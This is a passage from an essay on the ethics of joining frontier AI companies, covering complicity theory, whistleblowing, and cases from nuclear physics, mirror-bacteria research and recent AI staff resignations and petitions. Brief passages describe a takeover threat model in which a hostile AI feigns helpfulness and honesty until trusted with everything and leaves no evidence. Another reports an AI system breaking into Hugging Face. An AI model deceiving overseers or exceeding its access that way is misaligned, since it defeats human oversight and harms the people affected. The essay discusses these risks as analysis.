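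He also agreed that Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the company's communications staff informally updated. He admits that social pressure could still discourage him, and if he cannot do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat this as a strong reason to leave. He also hopes that if he came to think joining had been a mistake, he would admit it and leave.

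Carlsmith doesn't name a level of danger at which he would resign. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if he ran an AI company, he would want no part in developing a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell whether such a model was hostile, his decision to stop would depend mainly on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. An employee who adopted this test might therefore keep working on a model she thought could be hostile if she expected everyone to ignore a pause.

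One reader thought Carlsmith's post fully justified not joining Anthropic, and suggested that he could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. The post leaves open whether he would achieve more as a campaigner, because he chose not to explain how he compared his alternatives.

### Whether insiders could raise the alarm

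An employee may see evidence of danger that the public cannot, and some people join partly so that they can warn everyone in time. This plan has three problems. First, companies may restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, and a new recruit is unlikely to become senior soon. Second, a whistleblower can probably warn the public only once, because even if the law protects her job, the company can keep her away from secret work afterwards. She may therefore wait for better evidence until it is too late. Third, the danger may never become obvious to outsiders.

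The last problem would be worse if AI took over in the way Karnofsky himself describes. He told 80,000 Hours that a hostile AI system might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Employees would then have very little to report. He also notes that some business customers require companies to delete all records of their conversations, so an AI system could cause serious harm without leaving evidence that it was responsible.

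These problems count most against someone who joins mainly to blow the whistle. They matter less for a researcher who tests models and publishes the results, because she can do this repeatedly without waiting for a crisis. But she needs an employer that lets her publish bad news. 80,000 Hours thinks that complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference and can backfire, but that employees who take the risks seriously may still improve a company's culture.

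### Whether newcomers can steer a company

To slow a company down from within, a newcomer would have to gain influence, keep her own convictions, push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. Even if she succeeded, more reckless rivals might carry on. 80,000 Hours largely accepts this objection, and says that changing a company's decisions should not be a main reason for joining. But the objection is weaker against Karnofsky's cheap safety measures, because an employee who proposes a filter that costs little and protects the company's reputation doesn't have to overcome its commercial interests.

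Competition can also affect promises that are harder to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had linked the abilities of its models to the safeguards they would need. Many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and the new version dropped that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

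Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the discussion of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, given that it wasn't going to keep the promise.

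Karnofsky warned in 2025 that anyone who trusted a company because of an "ironclad commitment" would be disappointed. He told 80,000 Hours that people should judge a company by its whole record or trust no AI company at all. A recruit who follows this advice has to believe that her work lowers the risk even if the company keeps going, because she cannot justify her job by its promise to stop in time.

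The episode also shows that an employee can have a lot of influence, since Karnofsky had been at Anthropic for only about a year when he rewrote one of its main safety policies. But few new employees have his background and connections. He had run a large foundation and served on OpenAI's board, and he is married to Anthropic's president.

### Working on the same problem elsewhere

A job that passes the break-even test may still not be the best one available. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company would raise the odds by five in a million but bring superintelligence forward by an hour, for a net gain of 2.7 in a million. She would do more good at a non-profit if she could raise the odds by three in a million there without speeding anything up.

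80,000 Hours lists many such employers, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and non-profit research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. Anyone who can get a research job at a frontier AI company is probably good enough for at least some of them. These employers can't offer the same access to unreleased models or as much computing power, and they usually pay less. But Karnofsky thinks the public can see them as neutral, an advantage that no company can match. He lacks that advantage because of his marriage, and he says this is one reason Anthropic suits him better than it would suit many others.

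## How far responsibility depends on the job one does

A frontier AI company also employs many people who neither build its models nor make them safer. Suppose four people join one on the same day. One trains larger models, one does alignment research, one sells the models to businesses, and one runs the canteen. Suppose also that the critics are right that the company wrongs everyone alive by exposing them to a serious chance of death without their consent. Few people would hold the canteen manager as responsible as the engineer, but it is harder to explain why, or to say how responsible the other two are.

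Philosophers treat this as a problem of complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit or lead. If the company does nothing wrong, none of the four can be complicit.

### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks most people have too narrow a view of accountability. They assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians. If 999 aircraft had flown, just as many people would have died. Each airman could therefore truthfully say that he made no difference and could not have prevented the deaths.

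Kutz proposes that a person is accountable for what others do whenever she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause, regardless of how much difference she makes. A person who directly causes harm is accountable for that as well. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a discussion of his book, argues that an airman, unlike a man who stayed at home in Iowa, has a lasting connection to the deaths, though it doesn't accuse each airman of homicide. It says that the airman ought to feel regret and examine what he did, and that there would be something wrong with him if he didn't care.

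Kutz's principle explains how a fully replaceable engineer can share responsibility for the company's work. Extinction also resembles the wrongs Lawson discusses in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013). A genocide, for example, seems to be a wrong beyond the separate murders that make it up, and no single participant is guilty of the whole. Lawson starts from Kutz's principle to explain how individuals can still deserve blame, though he thinks the principle needs expanding.

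It is hard to decide who takes part. A reporter who travels with an army unit may or may not share responsibility when the unit kills a civilian. The blog post applies a stricter standard to people who voluntarily join a formal body. By that standard, even a shareholder who had no reason to know what the company was doing takes part, and so does the cook. She could object that she intends only to make lunch, not to build superintelligence. But even if she does take part, the principle doesn't determine how much less responsible she is than the engineer.

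### How to grade a contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to measure how far responsibility depends on a person's role. They first separate co-principals, who carry out a wrong together, from accomplices, who make a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong. In a bank robbery, the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with the men holding the guns. According to their 2017 summary of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise*, each co-principal is fully responsible for the outcome. A person who merely forgives the robbers long afterwards is not complicit, because she contributes nothing to the robbery.

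*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out how they grade accomplices. The first factor is responsibility, which depends on whether the person acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. The second is the size of her contribution. It is greater if the wrong could hardly have happened without her, if she acts close to the final harm, if nobody can undo what she did, and if she helped to make the plan. The third is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. The formula is

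blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

where badness is how bad the main wrong is. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her responsibility is zero because she has no real choice, so her blame is zero too. Somebody who dislikes the robbers' purpose but willingly lends them a car still gets some blame from the first half of the formula.

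The threshold for complicity is low. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a fertility clinic that pushes expensive extras of doubtful value. A doctor who offers these extras is complicit even if she doesn't share the clinic's commercial aims, because the clinic cannot provide them without doctors. A colleague who neither offers them nor objects is not complicit, because he contributes nothing, but he acquiesces and still ought to respond in some way.

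Stanbury and colleagues think that a person who is complicit owes a response, such as challenging the practice, reducing her own part in it, or openly explaining why she stays. She is not necessarily to blame, all things considered. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* quotes the book's conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and the book's example is Oskar Schindler.

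### Four jobs at one company

The engineer who trains larger models is probably a co-principal. If the wrong is exposing people to danger, training a dangerous model is part of committing it. But if the wrong is the killing itself, which some later system might do, her contribution is less direct. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* makes a similar distinction. It counts a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later abuses, and consultants as co-principals if they install a system to help an oppressive regime track innocent people.

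The salesman's contribution is secondary. The company spends some of the money he brings in on computers, which engineers use to train the next model. He is several steps from the danger and has no say in the plan, but he acts voluntarily and wants the company to grow. A salesman who wins a billion-dollar contract may still contribute more than a junior engineer.

The alignment researcher's responsibility is harder to judge. Lepora faced a comparable problem after giving a health talk in a war-torn country, when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, which might have spared his victims disease or pregnancy, but she wondered whether her answer made her complicit in the rapes. Alignment research can likewise reduce the damage from something the researcher thinks should not happen at all. It can also help the company more than Lepora's answer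 helped the soldier, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell.

An alignment researcher's reputation may help the company too. Carlsmith worries that when people who care about safety join an AI company, outsiders will trust it more than they should. He published his reasons for joining Anthropic partly to show how far he endorses the company, which is the kind of response Stanbury and colleagues ask for. The researcher could therefore be more complicit than the salesman and still have a much better justification, because the salesman's work does little to reduce the danger.

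The cook contributes least. If the canteen closed, the engineers would eat elsewhere and keep working. Lepora and Goodin discuss a postman in Nazi Germany whose deliveries included death sentences. He seems closer to the harm than the cook does, because the sentences had to be delivered. The cook may well know what the company is building, so the theory still applies to her to some extent. But she can justify working there by saying that she needs a job and her work makes almost no difference to the risk.

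These judgements depend on what people do rather than on their job titles. 80,000 Hours notes that an operations job can be useful if it helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. An alignment researcher who spends most of her time making a chatbot more pleasant may have a responsibility closer to a salesman's.

### Which jobs to recommend

80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies probably speed up AI, and it has the same reservations about human resources, design and operations as about sales. Those reservations presumably extend to running the canteen. But speeding up AI by a few seconds is very different from speeding it up by a day, so a cook and an engineer can both speed it up without doing comparable harm.

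The organisation also runs a job board, which advertises posts at frontier AI companies. In an online exchange, a critic complained that it listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including work on capabilities and lobbying, and that even the safety jobs existed for public relations. A member of the board's staff replied that its policy was not to list capabilities jobs at these companies. He also said it would not list a harmful job in the hope that a conscientious person would do less harm in it, or a job in which someone could do good only by doing it badly. It might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm if the board's users were likely to do better, but he couldn't think of an example.

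Another participant compared the listings to advertisements for prison guards. Someone who thinks prisons are deplorable might still want kind people to work in them, but would be dishonest to present the job simply as a way to help society. The comparison is fair when an adviser thinks a job is harmful and only hopes to put a better person in it, but not when the adviser believes a safety job is useful in itself.

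The critic's deeper objection was that nobody has shown that people can reliably align a superintelligence. If they can't, he argued, all safety research at these companies creates false confidence. One reply was that researchers could use each generation of aligned systems to help align the next. Neither side can prove its case. But even if alignment is impossible, some of the research could be valuable, because a researcher who demonstrated this, and whose employer was willing to publish the result, would give governments an excellent reason to stop the race.

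### Working for a company that does more harm than good

Some people think the matter is simpler, and that nobody should work at a company that makes the world worse. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on whether this is true.

He accepts that a new employee should, as a first approximation, expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If it does harm, she probably will too. But her particular job may do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows people working on AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

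Suppose again that a company's 5,000 employees together add half a percentage point, or 5,000 in a million, to the risk of extinction. Of these employees, 4,500 might each add 1.2 in a million while the other 500 each remove 0.8 in a million. The company does enormous harm, but one employee in ten makes the world safer by working there. Conversely, a company that lowers the risk overall could employ people who raise it.

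These figures should also make a recruit cautious. If nine jobs in ten are harmful and half the staff believe theirs are exceptions, most of that half are wrong. Carlsmith says anyone who makes this argument must look at the individual case and allow for bias and uncertainty. It would help to ask someone with no stake in the answer, and to write down beforehand what the work should achieve within a year.

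### Whether a moral constraint forbids joining at all

Someone who believes in moral constraints may think she cannot join a company that gambles with everyone's lives, even if her job there has good results. Carlsmith does not settle the theoretical question and relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition that some people who work on safety at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are acting rightly. That intuition is limited evidence, since he knows these people and was about to join some of them as a colleague.

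Which jobs the constraint applies to depends on what it forbids. A ban on endangering people without their consent applies to the engineer who trains larger models, but not to the alignment researcher if her work makes everyone safer on balance. A broader ban on knowingly helping others to endanger people also covers the salesman and any alignment work that helps the company build stronger models.

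Only a ban on being employed by the company would clearly rule out all four jobs, and it would have strange results. A nurse could treat injured workers at a chemical weapons plant if a hospital employed her but not if the plant did, even though the work and the patients would be the same.

The ban on helping is more plausible, but it may be weaker than the ban on doing the wrong oneself. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* observes that conventional medical ethics seems to treat complicity in a wrong as much less serious than committing it. For example, a common compromise lets doctors refuse to perform an abortion but expects them to refer the patient to another doctor. The paper argues that this gives complicity too little weight. If that is right, the alignment researcher needs a stronger justification than conventional medical ethics would require. She may still have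 one, because even a very small cut in extinction risk could matter enough to override the ban.

An opponent could reply that an alignment researcher may be a co-principal rather than a mere accomplice, because a company that wants to build superintelligence needs her work. She would then be like the lookout whose job is to stop a robbery from going wrong. This comparison fits a researcher who wants the company to win the race, but it fits badly if she thinks the company should stop, says so, and would be relieved if a government forced it to. It therefore fits Carlsmith badly, since he supports a coordinated halt. Two researchers who do the same experiments can share the company's purpose to very different degrees.

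### Ignorance, pressure and good intentions

A job can be wrong even if the person doing it deserves little blame. The most obvious excuse is not knowing about the danger. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who has never heard of the machine isn't to blame for breathing. But a person who throws a rock at someone's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks conclude that people are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did.

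Armies have already adapted civilian AI for war, so that use is easy to foresee. Whether AI could cause human extinction is more disputed. An engineer who studies the arguments and honestly concludes that the risk is negligible has a reasonable excuse if she turns out to be wrong. An engineer who has never looked into it is much harder to excuse when her own chief executive has publicly compared the danger to nuclear war. A cook at the same company may also have heard the warnings, but nobody expects her to assess the technical arguments.

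Pressure excuses people only to the extent that it takes away their choice. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an engineer who helps build an oppressive system because she would otherwise lose her job is still complicit. How far that threat excuses her surely depends on what losing the job would mean. A cook with two children and no savings has a better excuse than an engineer with offers from three other firms. A high salary also makes it harder to leave, but by tempting people to stay rather than threatening them.

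Good intentions affect only part of the formula. An engineer who dislikes the race shares little of its purpose, but she still contributes to it if she trains the next model. Lepora and Goodin think someone who contributes to a wrong to prevent a greater one should admit her contribution, and not claim that her motives make her innocent. Trusilo and Danks are more lenient towards developers who take real steps to make the harm less likely, such as testing a system's capabilities and monitoring how people use it. Those steps may fully answer the charge against them, though a few hours of testing before a release would hardly be enough when the danger is extinction.

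### Whether to stigmatise the staff

In 2025, people worried about extinction argued on an internet forum about whether to shame those who work in the AI industry. One participant wanted to call AI leaders and developers evil and ostracise them, then offer them a way back if they became whistleblowers. He argued that ten years of friendly persuasion had failed, and that people who speak politely about a threat to everyone's children don't sound as if they believe in it. He cited slavery, landmines and chemical weapons as cases where stigma had helped bring about change.

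Several people who shared his fears disagreed about the word "evil". One thought most staff at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but said that people can do this without having an evil character. Another wanted to call the work evil but not the workers, arguing that condemning them as people makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually.

Some of the people he wanted to shame also took part in the discussion. An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted that the tactic would work. When the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann came up, he said that the Holocaust had killed much of his extended family and that such comparisons made him less willing to talk. An employee who worked on capabilities at Anthropic accepted that one could reasonably accuse many people in the industry of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious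 moral failing. But he thought most people would fail in the same way. A critic answered that most people don't take jobs with so much power over everyone else, and that anyone who seeks such power has a greater duty to use it well.

That answer is convincing about engineers and executives, but not about cooks. Stigma that applies to everyone on the payroll ignores the differences in knowledge, choice and contribution that make some people more blameworthy than others. It may also affect the wrong people most, because alignment researchers who already fear extinction are likely to care what their critics think, while colleagues who consider the danger imaginary can ignore them. If the stigma persuades only the first group to leave, the company could become more reckless.

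### Changing jobs or changing employers

The formula for blame also allows a rough comparison between jobs and employers. The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1 for each factor. The badness of the work is 1 at company A and 0.5 at company B, perhaps because B takes more precautions.

| Job | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame at A | Blame at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
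| Training larger models | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Sales | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Alignment research | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Running the canteen | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

An engineer who moves from employer A to employer B and keeps training larger models lowers her score from 1.4 to 1.1. If she stays at A and switches to alignment research, her score falls to 0.3. The gap between the two jobs would be wider if she counted as a co-principal when training models, since she would then be fully responsible for the outcome.

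This result arises partly because the formula, oddly, adds the same amount for sharing a purpose no matter how bad the wrong is. Without that addition, her score would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 if she changed employers and to 0.2 if she changed jobs. Changing employers would then reduce her blame more than changing jobs only if B's work were less than a third as bad as A's.

Jobs can differ even more in their effect on the risk. At one company, an engineer who trains larger models may add to the risk of extinction while an alignment researcher reduces it. Two such engineers at different companies will usually both add to the risk, though by different amounts. Two jobs at one company can therefore differ more than the same job at two companies, and probably often do.

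The exception is a company that makes the world safer by becoming more powerful. The Anthropic employee in the forum exchange believes he works for one. He thinks his capabilities work lowers the risk overall, although he sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake, and he thinks the same work at other AI companies is probably quite harmful. If he is right, the choice of employer can decide whether capabilities work does good or harm, though it would still matter much less to the cook.

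## What scientists and employees have changed by staying, protesting and leaving

An engineer who says she is replaceable and a researcher who hopes to steer her employer are both predicting what would happen without them. Physicists who worked on nuclear weapons faced similar choices, and biologists have recently called for an end to one line of their own research. Since 2024, AI employees have also protested and resigned often enough that some of the results are visible. It is hard to tell what any of these scientists and employees caused, because a government or company may do what they want for its own reasons.

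### Physicists and the atomic bomb

The builders of the first atomic bomb also wondered whether they might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and three physicists, including Teller, later studied it in more detail. They found that the reaction would not spread because, at any temperature, the heated air would radiate energy away faster than it gained energy from fusion. But they still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

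Häggström calls this the one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet, and stresses that the project went ahead with its first test in July 1945 despite the remaining doubt. The main calculations in the report he quotes were older, but the report itself dates from 1946, so its closing sentence doesn't show what anyone believed on the day of the test. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance of disaster.

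The physicists who raised the worry got an answer that no outsider could have obtained, because the project was secret. They did not delay the test, and had little reason to once the answer was reassuring. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it anyway. A safety researcher who raises a similar worry at an AI company may get the company to run tests, but a reassuring result will prove much less, because there is no equation for the danger as there was for the physicists.

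In 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the atomic bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. The security services suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure couldn't persuade anyone and the work continued.

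In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that the reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity. Scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing from memory 40 years later, and he had a reason to judge his colleagues harshly. But many of them did join to beat Germany, and nearly all stayed when Germany was no longer building a bomb. Their example gives an engineer who says she would stop if her company's rivals did a reason to question whether she would.

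Rotblat had more influence later. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Many people credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though governments also had strong reasons of their own, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout. Rotblat may not have needed to leave Los Alamos to do this work, since Victor Weisskopf, who stayed there until the end of the war, also attended the first conference.

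Leo Szilard protested without leaving the Manhattan Project. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic test, he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in a declaration that Truman's government had planned independently of the petition and that did not mention the atomic bomb. Japan rejected the terms, and the United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

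Szilard had been far more influential in 1939, when he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He was asking the government for something it had military reasons to want. By the time he wrote his petition, the bomb was finished and the army no longer needed his help.

Other scientists protested earlier and through official channels. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a government advisory committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee included some of the most respected physicists in the world, and all eight members present agreed. Six thought the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. Truman overruled the committee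 three months later. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

The advice probably didn't delay the weapon, because nobody had a workable design until 1951. Bethe at first refused to work on it, then joined after the Korean War began, still hoping to find that it was impossible. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the weapon, so he lost his influence over later decisions.

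None of these protests stopped a weapon, but they weren't mass refusals. If half the staff of Los Alamos had left with Rotblat, the army would have found it very hard to replace them, and nobody knows what would have happened then.

### Biologists and mirror bacteria

Biologists have been more successful, at least so far. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it.

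In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They called on every institution to stop trying to create such bacteria and asked funders not to pay for the work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. Some would also restrict work on a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, because it would make a mirror bacterium much easier to create. Others object that a mirror ribosome could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

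Agreement was easier to reach than in AI, partly because no company stood to lose its income. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and the authors thought it would take at least ten years to build one. Only a handful of laboratories were working towards one, mostly with grants that funders could refuse to renew. The scientists could stop without ending their careers, because they could still work on mirror molecules, which offered most of the medical benefits. The danger was also fairly specific, so biologists could study which immune defences depend on molecular shape without first building the organism. Many AI researchers, by contrast, think they must build a dangerous system to learn how to control it.

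Adamala's decision is a clear example of a scientist changing plans because of the risk. It is less certain that the call has prevented anything, since nobody was close to succeeding. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the work gets cheap enough for a laboratory that disagrees to do it alone. But the case counts against the idea that someone will always do dangerous research anyway. When only a few groups in the world can do the research, the work of one that stops may go undone for years.

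### Exposing what companies wanted to keep quiet

Frontier AI companies have many more staff, customers and rivals than those laboratories, and their employees' clearest successes have been on much smaller matters than stopping the work. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had removed the provision from its recent exit documents, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

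One of those employees was Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would build advanced AI responsibly, and who refused to sign. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The blogger 不懂经 (2026) summarises the interviews in Chinese in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* and adds that Kokotajlo eventually kept his shares.

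Cause and effect are unusually clear here, because OpenAI changed the provision soon after the article appeared, and Altman's apology referred to it. The people who left made this possible, since employees see their exit papers only when they leave.

The effects may have spread beyond OpenAI. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI employees published a letter asking companies to allow open criticism, give up agreements that silence staff, support anonymous reporting and not retaliate against people who raise concerns. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the controversy helped convince legislators that existing law was inadequate, which led to a bipartisan US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers. A critical post about Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF...*, claims that the company had hidden similar clauses in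 its severance agreements and dropped them only after people criticised OpenAI's.

But the scandal did not reform the whole industry. In the same year, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed an agreement with a clause that he says "forbids any criticism forever". He complained formally in September 2026, and by his account nothing changed. The next month he resigned over Google's military work. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had also resigned, told the BBC about the clause, and Kirsch posted its text online. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November Google said it had removed the restriction on what new employees may say after they leave. It hasn't changed existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence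 Criticism*.

Kirsch made the same complaint about the same clause in private and then in public, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record. Publicity is the most likely explanation for the executive's promise, but Google may already have been reviewing the clause because of his complaint, and it has not said exactly when it changed the contracts for new staff.

OpenAI and Google could drop these clauses without delaying a model or losing a customer. Dropping them matters for extinction risk only if someone later uses the freedom to reveal a danger and others act on it.

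### Leaving with a warning

Other departures have attracted much attention without visibly changing what companies do. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Later that month Anthropic dropped from its safety policy what many people had read as a promise to pause. Sharma's resignation clearly didn't prevent this, but he had made no specific demand against which to judge its effect.

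In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in the New York Times about the company's advertising plans and the danger that ChatGPT would manipulate users. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, meaning that an ordinary human mistake should not be enough to cause a catastrophe (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

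Robinson had also tried staying. According to 不懂经's summary of his essay, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led work on its framework for handling dangerous models and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 releases. Outsiders know more about those models because of his work, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed any of the releases. He complained that rushing from one release to the next left him and his colleagues little time to consider fundamental changes.

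Some of these warnings have reached enormous audiences, which is an effect in itself. Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). In polls that autumn, many Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they had also just heard about AI systems hacking companies, so no one can say how much Coxon influenced them.

People who leave may achieve more in their next job than by resigning. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could go wrong within a few years. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies independently. He told New York Magazine that companies shouldn't judge their own work. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, worries that AI will change work in painful ways and wants to make the change gentler.

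The departure with the largest visible effect came earlier, when the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI over its approach to safety. Their company became OpenAI's biggest competitor, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* points out, so their departure added a company to the race. Whether this made the world safer depends on whether Anthropic's safety research and better example outweigh the extra competition, and people disagree about that.

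### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. This was presumably the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later said that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees of frontier AI companies.

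Some company leaders soon said similar things. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported him. The petition may have made it easier for Amodei to speak, because he could expect many of his staff, and some of his competitors' staff, to approve. But executives had reason to want a slowdown even without the petition, because an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face in July and other AI agents kept causing security incidents. Amodei had also warned about catastrophic risks for years.

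The slowdown that the executives endorsed was also mostly a collective one. A company can sincerely support that and still train its next model on schedule while it waits for the others. Similarly, in the dilemma between Ana and Ben, each would readily tell the other that they should both decline the job, then apply for it. A company slowing down by itself, or a government making all of them slow down, would be a stronger sign that the petition had worked. President Trump's accord with OpenAI that September was voluntary, so it did not require a slowdown.

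Signatories could also refuse to work on the next model. If 10% of employees did so, the effect would depend on who they were. The companies could probably replace a tenth of their sales staff within months, but they would struggle to replace a tenth of their best researchers, particularly all at once.

### Changing a company's politics

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other companies. So few people can do their work that last year companies offered the best of them hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed an Illinois bill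 on transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI explains the change differently. A spokesperson told Axios that the company values internal debate, but that the pace of its technological progress drives its policies. Curi's sources also say executives have been adapting to a political backlash. Once executives expected some regulation to pass, they had more to gain by influencing its wording than by opposing it.

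All of these explanations could be partly true, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose OpenAI would have backed the California bill with a probability of 60% if its staff had stayed silent, and that their pressure raised this to 80%. Then, out of 80 such cases in which the company backs the bill after staff pressure, it would have done so anyway in 60, and the staff made the difference in 20, or a quarter. In general, if pressure never backfires, the share of successes that it caused is

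(chance with pressure − chance without it) / chance with pressure

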